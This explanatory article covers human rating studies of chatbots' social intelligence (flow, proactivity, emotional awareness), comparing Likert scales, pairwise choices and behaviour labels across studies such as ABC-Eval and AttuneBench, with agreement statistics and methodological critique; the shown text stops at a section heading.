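# Human ratings of social intelligence in LLM chatbots: scoring flow, proactivity and emotional awareness

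## What a human rating study of a chatbot measures

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that has learned to continue text by training on huge amounts of it. Anyone can check a chatbot's arithmetic or the train times it gives, but whether a reply was tactful or a change of subject well timed is a matter of judgement, so researchers who want to measure social skill usually ask people. In a human rating study, people called raters talk with a chatbot, or read conversations others have had with it, and then score what they saw against written questions. The researchers average the scores and treat the result as a measure of the chatbot's social intelligence or one aspect of it.

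Raters often score flow, proactivity and emotional awareness. Flow is how smoothly a conversation continues and moves from one topic to another. Proactivity is bringing up, asking or offering something unprompted. Emotional awareness is recognising a person's feelings from the conversation and responding appropriately. Raters see only text, so all three terms describe how the chatbot writes, whether or not anything inside it resembles attention or feeling.

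### One small study, from start to finish

The study in *Towards Anthropomorphic Conversational AI Part I* (Wei, Li and Ding, 2025) is small enough to follow in full. The researchers, who work at Alibaba, wanted a chatbot that behaves more like a person, so they added several steps around Qwen-max, one of their company's LLMs, without training it further. For each exchange, one module describes the chatbot character's mood and the topic the character finds most interesting. Another estimates the user's mood and satisfaction with the topic. The modules can also suggest asking a question or changing the subject, and most of the chatbot's initiative comes from these suggestions. Alibaba has since released stronger models, so the scores are now of interest mainly for how the researchers got them.

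Six employees, three men and three women aged 26 to 35, each talked with the chatbot for 20 minutes. Wei and colleagues then used a sliding window to cut the logs into 340 excerpts, each with 20 consecutive messages from the user and the chatbot combined. Many of these excerpts must overlap. They randomly drew excerpts to make 30 sets of five.

Twelve other employees acted as raters. Each picked three sets at random, read the excerpts in them, and rated eight statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Scores on a short ordered scale like this are called Likert ratings. Each rater also answered an open question about the chatbot's strengths and weaknesses.

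The statement on flow described a smooth, consistent conversation in which the chatbot kept up, understood references to earlier points and expressed coherent thoughts. Several of the other statements also combined more than one claim. On proactivity, raters judged whether the chatbot volunteered feelings, opinions or curiosity instead of answering mechanically or quizzing the user. Another statement described a chatbot that went along naturally when the user changed the subject. The statement closest to emotional awareness described a chatbot that recognized the user's emotions, noticed when they changed and responded suitably.

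| What the statement described | Group | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, consistent flow | Conversational intelligence | 5.00 | 5.50 |
| Proactivity | Conversational intelligence | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| Handling the user's topic changes | Conversational intelligence | 5.42 | 5.50 |
| Language that suits the situation | Conversational intelligence | 4.25 | 4.00 |
| Expressing its own emotions | Social intelligence | 4.92 | 5.50 |
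| Expressing its own interests | Social intelligence | 4.25 | 4.50 |
| Recognising the user's emotions | Social intelligence | 4.75 | 5.00 |
| Exploring the user's interests | Social intelligence | 4.92 | 5.00 |

All eight averages are above 4, the midpoint of the scale. The lowest were for language and for the chatbot's expression of its own interests. In their written answers, raters complained of repeated phrases, too many emojis, over-structured messages and a formal tone in casual chat, which helps explain the language score. They also praised the chatbot for showing interest in particular topics and for withdrawing from one conversation after a user insulted it.

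The averages are reported to two decimals but are less precise than that. Each is a whole number of twelfths (5.42 is 65 divided by 12), so there were probably twelve scores per statement, one from each rater for everything that rater had read. Flow averaged a quarter of a point higher than recognition of the user's emotions, a gap that would have closed if one rater had given the emotion statement a 7 instead of a 4. Wei and colleagues also describe the numbers loosely. They call the language scores a "mixed experience" and the chatbot's awareness of itself and of the user "overall strong", but its expression of its own interests, which they count towards that awareness, has the same average as language.

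In their abstract, Wei and colleagues go further and write that the framework "significantly enhanced" the chatbot's social and conversational intelligence. That claim needs a baseline, and the obvious one is Qwen-max playing the same character without the extra modules, scored by the same raters. The paper's charts show only the framework's scores, so readers can't tell whether the modules helped a great deal or whether Qwen-max alone would also have earned a 5 for flow. Wei and colleagues also report no significance test that would support the word "significantly".

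The paper also gives no agreement statistic, which measures how consistently different raters score the same material. A good one would have been hard to compute, because twelve raters each chose three of the thirty sets, an average of 1.2 raters per set. The paper acknowledges that it includes no large-scale human evaluation and no ablation study across different LLMs (an ablation removes or swaps one part of a system to find out what that part contributes), and that it mainly presents the design. The evidence shows only that twelve people at one company read excerpts from six colleagues' chats and, on average, mildly agreed that the chatbot conversed well.

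Studies of this size are common in the field. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 papers from leading conferences on language technology and human-computer interaction that introduced systems for people to use with an LLM. Only five had more than 30 participants. Of the 25 that quantitatively measured how a system performed in use, eight reported only users' Likert ratings.

### Where the three qualities come from

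Researchers were interested in these traits before the current generation of chatbots. Chaves and Gerosa (2020), in *How should my chatbot interact?*, narrowed about a thousand papers on text chatbots to 56 that reported on social behaviour. They coded the findings by hand into eleven characteristics under three headings: conversational intelligence, social intelligence, and personification, meaning the identity and personality that a chatbot presents. Wei and colleagues use the same three headings in their framework, although their reference list does not include the survey.

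The survey lists proactivity by name, and 18 of the 56 papers dealt with it. Chaves and Gerosa say a proactive chatbot may start an exchange, suggest a new topic, add information or ask a follow-up question. Flow is part of what they call conscientiousness, a chatbot's capacity to show attention to the conversation, follow its course, and treat each message as part of a whole. Emotional awareness is narrower than their "emotional intelligence", a term from psychology that also includes expressing feelings and regulating one's reactions. The Alibaba statement about the chatbot's own emotions therefore falls outside emotional awareness.

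The survey also gives reasons to expect these qualities to be hard to score. In one study it covers, ten of the 14 users preferred a chatbot that took the lead and volunteered information. But in an earlier study of their own, Chaves and Gerosa found that users ignored many of the new topics chatbots introduced because they were irrelevant or came at the wrong time. Other users described a chatbot with the persona of an emotional buddy as "overly caring". More initiative and more warmth do not always make a conversation better, so raters have to judge whether they suited the moment, and raters can disagree.

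Chaves and Gerosa's survey and the paper by Wei and colleagues both classify flow and proactivity as conversational intelligence and emotional awareness as social intelligence. Other work often uses "social intelligence" for all three. The two papers disagree about careful use of language, which the survey puts under social intelligence and Wei and colleagues put under conversational intelligence. If Wei and colleagues had followed the survey, their social scores would have included the complaints about emojis and formal tone.

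### Who scores, and how much at a time

Participant raters score conversations they took part in, while observer raters score transcripts of other people's conversations. All twelve raters at Alibaba were observers, and the six people who had talked with the chatbot gave no scores.

Observer ratings take less work to collect, because many observers can rate the same conversation and nobody has to hold a new one. But according to *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (Finch and Choi, 2020), an outside rater can at best estimate how satisfied the user was, and bases that estimate on his or her own opinions. This matters most for emotions. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), people labelled their own emotions in posts they had written, and outside readers then labelled the same posts from a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral". Agreement was weak. Cohen's kappa, which is 1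 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion and the reader. Observers of a chatbot conversation have more context than readers of a post. Still, the Alibaba raters who judged whether the chatbot had recognised a user's feelings were comparing its reply with their own guess at those feelings. The user worked at the same company, so the researchers could have asked.

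Studies also differ in how much text one score covers. A dialogue-level rating covers a whole conversation, and a turn-level rating covers one chatbot message. A study can collect both. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, exchange six messages each with a chatbot. After every reply, the worker marked whether it was engaging, human-like or interesting, and at the end rated the chatbot as a whole from 1 to 5.

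The average of a conversation's turn-level ratings can differ from its dialogue-level rating. In *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (2021), averaged turn-level ratings tracked observers' dialogue-level ratings reasonably well, but not participants'. The paper's explanation is that observers can reread the transcript, while participants in a spoken conversation may have forgotten its beginning by the time they rate it. Later turns also influenced the overall score more than earlier ones.

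*Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same distinction without human raters. It used an LLM judge, a language model that scores conversations, to compare 16 systems playing characters in Chinese private messaging. The judge scored five aspects of single messages and five of whole conversations. Systems that wrote fluent messages did not necessarily produce a coherent conversation. A chatbot can sound natural line by line and still repeat its questions or forget what the user has told it, which a rater can't detect by reading one message at a time. These results depend on how well the judge's scores match those people would give.

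The Alibaba scores fit neither type neatly. Raters read excerpts of conversations and apparently gave each statement one score for fifteen excerpts together. If flow was good in ten excerpts and broke down in five, the rater could give only one number, and the researchers could not identify the five. When an excerpt started in the middle of a chat, raters also could not see what came before it. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their samples may not contain references to past conversation, which makes memory hard to judge.

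### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if it comes out the same when it should. In rating studies, the usual concern is inter-rater reliability, which is how consistently different raters score the same material, beyond what chance would give. Researchers can also ask the same raters again a month later, or check whether several questions about one quality get similar answers. Ma and colleagues found that the papers in their review hardly ever included either check, and that those reporting reliability gave almost exclusively the inter-rater kind.

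Validity is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the quality it is named after. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gives the standard view in psychology that high reliability is necessary for high validity but does not guarantee it. Suppose that twelve raters read the same conversation and all give the chatbot a 6 for emotional awareness because it writes warm sentences. Their score is highly reliable, but if the user was annoyed and the chatbot never noticed, it measures warmth rather than emotional awareness. When raters disagree widely, their average is weak evidence about the conversation because it depends heavily on who happened to read it.

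Validity also depends on what a researcher wants to conclude. The Alibaba averages are decent evidence that colleagues liked what they read, but weaker evidence about how the chatbot would treat a stranger in distress, because the excerpts may not have included anyone in distress. Six employees trying out their company's chatbot for 20 minutes had little reason to be grieving or frightened, and Wei and colleagues do not report how many of the 340 excerpts contained strong emotion. Scores can also reflect things they are not meant to measure. A rater tired of emojis may mark the chatbot down for emotional awareness as well as language, and because the study has only one overall score per rater for each statement, its results can't distinguish that irritation from a real failure to notice how the user felt.

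## Writing the questions and choosing the rating format

Some of the problems with the Alibaba scores began when the researchers wrote the statements for raters. Before anyone can rate "flow", researchers have to decide which features of a transcript count as good flow, how raters should record them, and whether one answer covers a message, a conversation or a pair of conversations. Studies differ widely in these choices. Two studies of chatbots from around 2021 compared the main options and reached partly different conclusions about which works best.

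### From a quality to a question

*Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, by Finch and Choi, reviews 20 papers on open-ended chatbots published since 2018. In 16 of them, people rated the chatbot on named qualities such as fluency or relevance. Finch and Choi counted 21 different names, 11 of which occurred in only one paper. Often several names covered the same thing. One paper used "consistency" to mean that a reply was fluent and grammatical, which other papers called "fluency", "readability" or "grammaticality". The nine papers that rated fluency used scales of 0 to 2, 0 to 3, 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, so a score of 2 could be the best possible or nearly the worst.

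Finch and Choi merged the overlapping names into eight qualities, each with a one-sentence definition: grammaticality, relevance, informativeness, emotional understanding, engagingness, consistency, proactivity and overall quality. Emotional understanding, which is close to emotional awareness, means that replies show a grasp of the user's current emotional state and react to it appropriately. Proactivity covers only moving the conversation actively and appropriately between topics, so a chatbot would get no credit for offering unrequested help. Flow isn't on the list, but relevance and consistency cover parts of it, and proactivity covers the handling of topic changes.

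Even a clearly defined, well-worded question can't separate good conversations from bad ones if nearly every conversation gets the same answer. One of the two authors rated 100 conversations between users and the team's own chatbot from the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for university teams. The average score for emotional understanding stayed between 1.00 and 1.33 out of 5, whether that author rated the conversation overall as terrible or excellent, because the team had not designed the chatbot to respond to emotions.

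For overall quality, the author and the users both gave scores along the whole scale, but the scores hardly matched. Cohen's kappa between them was 0.13, and it rose only to 0.22 when Finch and Choi reduced the scale to "low" and "high". The users had taken part in the conversations and the author had only read them, which probably explains some of the disagreement. A question about overall quality also leaves each person to decide whether interesting facts, good manners or staying on the subject matters most.

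### Two Alibaba statements, rewritten

Wei and colleagues' statement on flow combines smoothness, references to earlier points and "natural and coherent" thoughts in one item. Survey researchers call such an item double-barrelled because it makes more than one claim but allows only one answer. If a chatbot chats easily for twenty messages but once confuses the user's sister with the user's mother, one rater might give a 6 for the ease and another a 3 for the mix-up. Both have read the transcript correctly, but the developers can't tell from the average of 4.5 that the chatbot chatted easily or that it confused the two relatives.

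The adjectives "smooth" and "natural" cause trouble too. One person finds it natural when a friend suddenly changes the subject, and another finds it rude. Unless the question defines these words, some of the variation in scores will come from raters applying different standards.

The published questionnaire has anchors, or descriptions of what a rating means, only at the two ends of its scale. All eight Alibaba averages fell between the ends, where the points have no descriptions. An agreement scale also mixes up how good the conversation was with how sure the rater is. A 4 might mean that the flow was mediocre, that some excerpts flowed and others didn't, or that the rater couldn't tell.

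The emotion statement, which combines recognising feelings, noticing changes in them and responding suitably, has the same faults. It also assumes that the user showed some emotion. A rater whose fifteen excerpts were all small talk has no right answer to give, and may choose 4 for "can't say" or 7 because nothing went wrong.

Single, observable versions might look like this:

| Quality | Rewritten question | Answers |
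|---|---|---|
| Flow | In this excerpt, how many of the chatbot's messages ignored what the user had just said? | 5 = none, 4 = one, 3 = two, 2 = three or four, 1 = five or more |
| Emotional awareness | Does the user's latest message state or clearly imply a feeling? If so: does the chatbot's reply refer to that feeling? | Yes or no to each |

Raters can answer both questions by pointing to lines in the transcript. The flow question still needs a rule that acknowledging what the user said and then changing the subject does not count as ignoring it. Otherwise raters would mark initiative down as poor flow. The opening part of the emotion question excludes messages in which the user showed no feeling, so the chatbot doesn't lose points for not responding to one.

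The new questions are also narrower, so they lose some of what the original statements covered. A chatbot that tells a grieving user "I see you're sad, cheer up!" passes the emotion question. Tact needs a separate question, which raters will agree on less, and so do misread references. Fully splitting the two Alibaba statements would produce perhaps eight questions, which would make the ratings more expensive.

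Instructions can remove some of the remaining guesswork. The instructions for labeling antisocial messages in *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) list what counts, such as a clear insult, and what doesn't, such as arguing in good faith. Raters in doubt are asked to consider whether most people would find the message shockingly inappropriate in its context. In one worked example, one speaker calls pizza the best food and the other answers "You're crazy". The reply is literally an insult, but it isn't antisocial because its likely purpose is to express an opinion.

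Researchers can also test several wordings before a study. For ACUTE-Eval, a method in which raters read two conversations and choose the better speaker, Li and colleagues (2019) tried alternative phrasings and kept those on which raters agreed most. One of these questions is "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" This is a sensible way to make ratings more reliable, but it doesn't test whether they are valid.

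Raters can give nearly the same answer to different questions. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith and colleagues adapted the ACUTE-Eval questions and had participants choose between two replies according to which they preferred, which sounded more human or which was more interesting. In two of the three chatbot comparisons, the winner's share was nearly the same for every question. When participants marked single replies with all three questions on one screen, the answers differed more. For the strongest chatbot, they marked 70% of replies as engaging and 70% as human-like, but only 44% as interesting. Smith and colleagues suspect that seeing the questions together helped people tell them apart.

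### What each format demands of a rater

A dialogue-level Likert rating is quick to give, but the rater does all the averaging mentally, and the researcher never learns how.

Rating each turn on a Likert scale shows where a conversation went wrong, but raters must also score messages that are hard to score. "Hi, how are you?" has no obvious 1-to-5 score for emotional understanding, and a conversation contains many such lines.

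In a pairwise comparison, the rater chooses between two conversations or between two replies to the same message. Smith and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people are more reliable at telling things apart than at placing each one on an absolute scale. Comparisons also avoid the problem of a strict rater's 3 meaning the same as somebody else's 4. But the preferred option may still be bad, and two whole conversations usually differ in what the users talked about as well as in how the chatbots behaved.

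With behaviour labels, the rater reads a definition, such as "the response ignores what the user just said", and decides yes or no for each message. The researcher then reports a rate, for instance that 10% of messages ignored the user, which readers can understand without having to interpret a scale. The rater has to learn the definitions and will miss any behaviour that is not on the list.

### ABC-Eval: one set of conversations, four formats

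Finch, Finch and Choi tested all four formats on the same conversations. They call the behaviour labels ABC-Eval, short for Annotation of Behaviors in Chat Evaluation. In October 2021 they picked six leading chatbots, had ten students try them, and dropped two of the chatbots. One of these, CEM, was built to write empathetic replies and averaged 1.1 out of 5 for quality. When a student asked what it did for work, it answered "I am sure you will do great!" CEM had good published results on single replies, and a rater who saw only one of its cheerful messages would not have guessed how bad a conversation with it was.

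The other four were BlenderBot 2; a version of the original BlenderBot that a second model had screened for contradictions; BART-FiD-RAG, which looks up information before replying; and Emora, an Alexa Prize winner. Forty-six undergraduates held 400 conversations with them, 100 per chatbot, averaging 30 messages each. The students scored each of their own conversations from 1 to 5 on the eight qualities from the 2020 survey. After each pair of conversations, they also chose the better one on each quality.

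Observer raters from SurgeHQ, a company that supplies paid annotators, then scored all 400 transcripts. They rated the eight qualities for the whole dialogue, for each turn and by choosing between pairs of conversations, and added 16 behaviour labels, for a total of 40 labels per conversation. Two of the behaviour labels concern emotion. "Empathetic" marks a message that understands someone's feelings and reacts appropriately, and "lack of empathy" marks one that misunderstands them or reacts badly. Others mark messages that ignore the user, are irrelevant to the topic, repeat earlier content, follow up on the user's ideas or switch to a new topic. A second rater scored 100 randomly chosen conversations and 50 pairs to measure agreement (later papers using the data count 108 and 54).

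Finch and colleagues needed several attempts to get raters to agree on the behaviour labels. In the first pilot, raters had to watch for four to nine behaviours at once, and Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic on which 1 is perfect and about 0 is chance, was only 0.18. It rose to 0.49 after the researchers divided the work into tasks with one to four labels each. Part of the rise came from using more graduate students, but alpha among graduate students alone still rose from 0.39 to 0.50. For the main study, raters also trained on three practice conversations per task. They saw explanations of their mistakes and could start work only if they made few errors on the last conversation.

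In the main study, raters agreed more on most of the behaviour labels than on Likert ratings or pairwise choices, which were about equally unreliable. Later papers by the group give figures for the same SurgeHQ raters. *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023) reports an alpha for emotional understanding of 0.26 with dialogue-level ratings and 0.20 with pairwise choices. For proactivity, the figures are 0.24 and 0.25. The agreement rates for 1,634 chatbot messages in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (Finch, Paek and Choi, 2023) work out at alphas of about 0.51 for "empathetic", 0.44 for "lack of empathy", 0.57 for ignoring the user, 0.55 for repetition and 0.46 for irrelevance.

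Behaviour labels roughly doubled agreement on emotion, but the gain for staying on topic was smaller. Alpha for relevance was 0.30 with dialogue-level ratings but 0.44 with pairwise choices, almost as high as for the irrelevance label. Raters still disagree often when alpha is near 0.5. For the "empathetic" label, the two raters gave the same answer for 77% of messages, and when one said yes, the other agreed only about 70% of the time.

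The yes-or-no format may not explain the whole gain. The ABC-Eval paper describes practice conversations and screening only for the behaviour labels. For the Likert ratings and pairwise choices, raters saw the one-sentence definitions from 2020, which had not been revised over several pilots. With training and equally detailed instructions, raters might have agreed better on a 1-to-5 scale too.

The researchers also checked which format best predicted the quality scores students had given their own conversations. Behaviour labels generally did better than the matching Likert ratings, and pairwise choices did worst. Emotional understanding, relevance and consistency were most closely tied to the students' scores, and common-sense mistakes were among the strongest single predictors. Together, the behaviour labels explained more of the variation in the scores than any other format, and most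 of the important labels added information that the others did not. The dialogue-level ratings overlapped much more. One likely reason is a halo effect, in which one person gave all eight ratings in a single sitting and their general impression pulled the separate scores together.

Finch and colleagues counted how many of the six pairs of chatbots differed at p < 0.05 under each format, using 32 conversations per chatbot.

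| Format | Emotion | Proactivity or topic | Relevance | Median minutes per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour labels | 3 (empathetic), 5 (lack of empathy) | 5 (follow-up), 5 (topic switch) | 2 (ignores user), 2 (irrelevant) | 15.2 |
| Turn-level Likert | 1 | 4 | 3 | 19.9 |
| Dialogue-level Likert | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Pairwise comparison | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4.4 (apparently per pair) |

The 15.2 minutes cover only the behaviour labels that the researchers recommended keeping. All sixteen took 25.6 minutes. The comparison with turn-level ratings also changes if a study needs only one quality. Finch and colleagues paid $1.15 per conversation for the two emotion labels, $0.70 for a turn-level rating of emotional understanding, and $0.60 for all eight dialogue-level ratings together. They based the rates on how long the tasks took in a pilot.

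Small differences in the table mean little. Even if there were no real differences on a label, at least one of the six pairs would still test as different about a quarter of the time, if the tests were independent. The behaviour labels may also have had a statistical advantage, because the researchers compared proportions of messages and each conversation contains about fifteen chatbot messages. Messages from one conversation resemble each other, so if the test treated each message as a separate observation, it probably overstated the evidence.

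With those reservations, dialogue-level ratings of emotion look better than their low agreement suggests. They distinguished as many pairs of chatbots as the "empathetic" label did, in a fraction of the time. The behaviour format did better only on "lack of empathy", so these chatbots may have differed mostly in their failures. For proactivity, the follow-up and topic-switch labels were best at telling chatbots apart, but neither is among the nine labels that Finch, Paek and Choi later described as the most informative about conversation quality. Counting how often a chatbot follows up or changes the subject doesn't show whether users welcomed it.

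### Smith and colleagues: no overall winner

Smith and colleagues compared five methods and found a less clear-cut result. In two of them, participants talked to a single chatbot and gave either turn-level marks or dialogue-level ratings. In the third, participants saw replies from two chatbots after every message they sent and picked one, and the conversation continued from that reply. The other two followed ACUTE-Eval, in which observers chose between two finished conversations. These were either conversations people had held with the chatbots or conversations each chatbot had held with itself.

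All the chatbots were variants of BlenderBot, a system from Facebook's research group. The researchers compared the full version, with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), with three others. One was identical except that it had no minimum reply length, one was much smaller, and one had never gone through the final training on conversations. They expected the full version to win and judged each method by how clearly it did. For the two methods without a direct comparison, they drew scores at random and counted how often the full version's were higher. These are its win rates when the question was which chatbot the rater preferred:

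| What the other chatbot lacked | Choice between replies | Choice between conversations with people | Turn-level marks | Dialogue-level Likert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum reply length | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Size | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| Training on conversations | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

Side-by-side choices were best at detecting the difference in length, which is easy to miss unless the two texts appear together. For the chatbot without conversational training, choosing between replies worked far better than the other methods. Its replies often made little sense in context, which Smith and colleagues think people notice more during a conversation than when reading it afterwards. The smaller chatbot was hard to tell from the full one by any method, though dialogue-level ratings did slightly better than the rest.

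However, a high win rate shows that a method's results matched what the researchers expected, not necessarily that it measured well. If raters simply like longer messages, a format that makes length conspicuous will produce a decisive result that may have little to do with conversational skill. Three comparisons are also too few to support general rules, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge.

They also warn that ratings can be unstable over time. When they split the data into chunks collected over time, the dialogue-level ratings varied most. Scores for a single chatbot also depended heavily on the day of collection, perhaps because different crowdworkers were online, so the researchers ran all four chatbots at the same time. Comparing a new chatbot's 4.2 from this month with an old one's 4.0 from last year is unreliable for the same reason.

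Pairwise comparison looks strong in Smith and colleagues' study and weak in ABC-Eval, probably largely because the questions differed. Smith and colleagues asked for general verdicts, such as which chatbot the rater would rather talk to or which seemed more human. The ABC-Eval raters had to compare conversations on specific qualities, such as emotional understanding, which is hard to do after reading two long transcripts. The ABC-Eval results on overall quality fit this explanation, with an alpha of 0.47 for pairwise choices and 0.29 for dialogue-level ratings. Pairwise choices had a different weakness in the 2023 comparison of rater groups, where the results for pairs of chatbots varied more between groups than they did with Likert ratings.

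### Behaviour labels on newer chatbots

The chatbots in both studies made crude mistakes. In ABC-Eval, they ignored the user in about 10% of their messages, and 10–20% of their messages contained something irrelevant. Current LLMs make such mistakes much less often, so raters would answer "no" to most of those questions nearly every time. Rare behaviours are difficult to measure. Even in ABC-Eval, the estimates of agreement between raters on antisocial and incomprehensible messages were very uncertain because there were so few of them.

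Newer studies have therefore added other behaviours to the list. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), raters marked whether LLMs showed human-like behaviours, including empathy and explicit references to a relationship with the user. For the label "agency", pairs of raters agreed 72% of the time, but alpha was only 0.25. Alpha was low because it corrects for chance agreement, and raters answering at random with the same overall share of yeses would have agreed roughly 62% of the time. Percentage agreement was highest for explicit references to the relationship and lowest for empathy, as one would expect if raters agree more on what they can find in the words than on what they have to infer from the tone.

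*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) reports much better agreement. It defines 49 codes for signs of emotional overreliance and relational harm in conversations with AI companions, and several people marked each code as present or absent in each transcript. Median alpha was 0.76 before the raters discussed their disagreements. Alpha could be calculated for 36 codes, and 34 of them reached at least 0.60. The other two were a user's distress after a conflict (0.58) and compulsive returning to the chatbot (0.53). The remaining 13 codes had no alpha because the final data contained no confirmed examples of those behaviours.

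Two studies used yes-or-no answers but reported alphas of 0.25 and 0.76, so the format alone doesn't determine how well raters agree. The studies also differed in the behaviours rated, the conversations and the raters, so we can't tell which of these caused the gap. Agreement varies among experts too. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), experts scored empathy with four overlapping sets of questions, and alpha ranged from 0.29 to 0.78 depending on the question.

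### Choosing a format for the job

A pairwise comparison with one general preference question is the natural way to find out which of two systems people would rather talk to. If the systems differ in whether single replies make sense, participants should choose between replies as they chat. If the difference builds up over many messages, observers should compare whole conversations. Raters should give a reason for each choice, as Smith and colleagues required, because the reasons can show that a system won only by writing more. When systems are ranked on one quality, such as emotional awareness, the ABC-Eval results favour scoring each conversation separately, with behaviour labels or anchored dialogue-level ratings, and collecting the scores for both systems over the same days.

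Developers need behaviour labels to diagnose faults. A list of the messages in which the chatbot repeated a question shows them where to start, whereas an average flow rating of 3.1 does not. Each rater should handle only a few labels at a time and practise on conversations with known answers. It helps to have some raters write free comments first. The Alibaba raters complained about emojis in response to the open question, and a list of labels drawn up in advance would probably have missed the problem.

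Pairwise comparison needs at least two systems, so it can't be used to describe a single one. For that purpose, Finch and colleagues recommend a dialogue-level rating of overall quality, together with behaviour labels for particular strengths and weaknesses. The rates calculated from the labels are more informative than the rating, because an average of 5 out of 7 means little without another system's score beside it. However, the rates need the right denominator. The ABC-Eval chatbots reacted to feelings appropriately in about 40% of their messages, which sounds poor, but many of those messages were replies to users who had expressed no feeling. Counting only the replies to users who had expressed one, as in the rewritten emotion question, gives a figure that a reader can interpret.

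## Choosing who rates

Counting only the replies to users who had expressed a feeling works if raters can tell which users those were. Users know whether they expressed a feeling, but other raters have to infer it from the text, and their accuracy depends on who they are and what the researchers have told them.

Participant raters know what they felt and wanted, including things they never typed. But each conversation has only one of them, so nobody else can check the score from the same position. Observer raters can check one another, but they have to guess at the user's feelings. Crowdworkers are easy to recruit in large numbers and react much as ordinary readers do. A trained expert, such as a counsellor, may notice bad advice in a warm reply that the user might not recognise as bad for months, but can't know whether the user found the reply comforting. Researchers also have to decide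 whether to tell raters that an AI wrote the messages, because knowing this can change how they score the same messages.

### AttuneBench: participants set the standard

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) uses participants' own annotations to test how well LLMs read people. The participants were eleven adults in the United States, all native English speakers, five of whom reported a mental health diagnosis. For each conversation, a participant got a random topic from a list of 50, such as debt, dating or cooking, and discussed it with one of eight LLMs without knowing which. Participants rated their mood before and after on a standard questionnaire of 20 emotions, and could mark any turn at which their mood shifted, naming the emotion and its strength.

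Afterwards, participants went back through the chat turn by turn. For each reply, they answered at least ten of 36 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it acknowledged their feelings or gave advice before asking anything. They answered each question twice, once for what the reply did and once for what they would have wanted. The LLM used these preferences to write a second reply, and the participant wrote a third and then compared the three in pairs. Lubrano and colleagues allowed 30 to 90 minutes per conversation, and 162 of the 200 conversations ended after five or six exchanges.

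Eleven newer models then read all 200 conversations one turn at a time and predicted the annotations. At the end of each conversation they also predicted the participant's overall ratings of the chatbot on four aspects of emotional intelligence, such as perceiving emotion and managing it. A high score therefore means that a model guessed the participant's answers well, not that people liked talking to it. These are the results for six of the eleven:

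| Model | Emotion tags (0 to 1, with credit for near misses) | Yes-or-no preferences | Preferred reply (chance is 50%) | Overall ratings (100% is exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.255 | 76.7% | 64.6% | 73.7% |
| MiMo v2 Pro | 0.263 | 79.7% | 59.8% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.261 | 82.1% | 53.8% | 81.2% |
| Mistral Large | 0.227 | 82.7% | 51.7% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.251 | 79.1% | 51.2% | 69.8% |
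| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.257 | 81.7% | 45.0% | 81.6% |

The models' rankings differ by task. Opus 4.7 was the best of the eleven models at predicting which reply a participant preferred and the worst at predicting the yes-or-no preferences. Qwen did worse than chance on preferred replies but came first on overall ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is not in the table, scored highest on emotion tags (0.278) but was at chance on preferred replies.

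Lubrano and colleagues conclude that emotional intelligence splits into largely separate abilities, but their evidence is stronger for some splits than for others. When they counted only exact matches on emotion tags, ten of the models scored between 0.133 and 0.141. The order of those ten is close to arbitrary, so its disagreement with other rankings is weak evidence of a separate ability. The split between preferred replies and yes-or-no preferences is better supported. An Opus model led on preferred replies for seven of the eleven participants, and Opus 4.7 trailed Mistral Large on yes-or-no preferences for at least nine. However, three participants supplied 128 of the 200 conversations, so the results depend heavily on those three people's preferences.

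Every model was 3 to 8 percentage points more accurate at predicting what participants said a reply had done than at predicting what they would have wanted. That makes sense, since a transcript shows whether a reply asked a question, but not whether the user wanted to be asked.

### Three outsiders read the same conversations

In a small pilot, Lubrano and colleagues also gave the task to people. Three annotators each read the same seven randomly chosen conversations and predicted the participants' answers. They saw the transcripts and the three versions of each reply, but not which version the chatbot had sent or anything about who the participant was.

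| What the annotators predicted | Agreement between pairs of annotators | Match with the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no preferences | Kappa 0.38 to 0.51 | 74% to 81% |
| Preferred reply | Kappa -0.02 to 0.23 | 50% to 72% |
| Emotion tags | 22.5% mean overlap | F1 of 0.17 to 0.19 |

Overlap is the number of emotions both annotators tagged divided by the number at least one tagged. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a reader names emotions the participant didn't report or misses ones the participant did.

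Three annotators guessed which replies a chatbot's user had preferred, and one pair agreed no more often than chance. All three were guessing the same person's choice, so whenever two of them disagreed, at least one was wrong. Lubrano and colleagues interpret the low kappas as genuine disagreement among people about which replies are better. But the kappas are better evidence that annotators can learn little from a transcript about what its user preferred, and perhaps that they relied on their own taste instead.

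The annotators did about as well as the LLMs. The average model matched 80% of the yes-or-no preferences in these seven conversations and 54% of the preferred replies. Lubrano and colleagues also compare the annotators with the best model for each conversation, which averaged 66.5% on preferred replies, but choosing the best model after seeing the results overstates how well the models did.

One annotator in the pilot happened to have been the user in one of the seven conversations, and weeks later he tried to reproduce his own answers. He matched 80.5% of his yes-or-no preferences, compared with 73.4% for other people's conversations. He matched only 60% of his choices between replies, and he gave a different answer on how well the chatbot had met his needs. This is one person and one conversation, but if participants can't fully reproduce their own answers, no observer or LLM should be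 expected to match them perfectly.

### Reading other people's emotions

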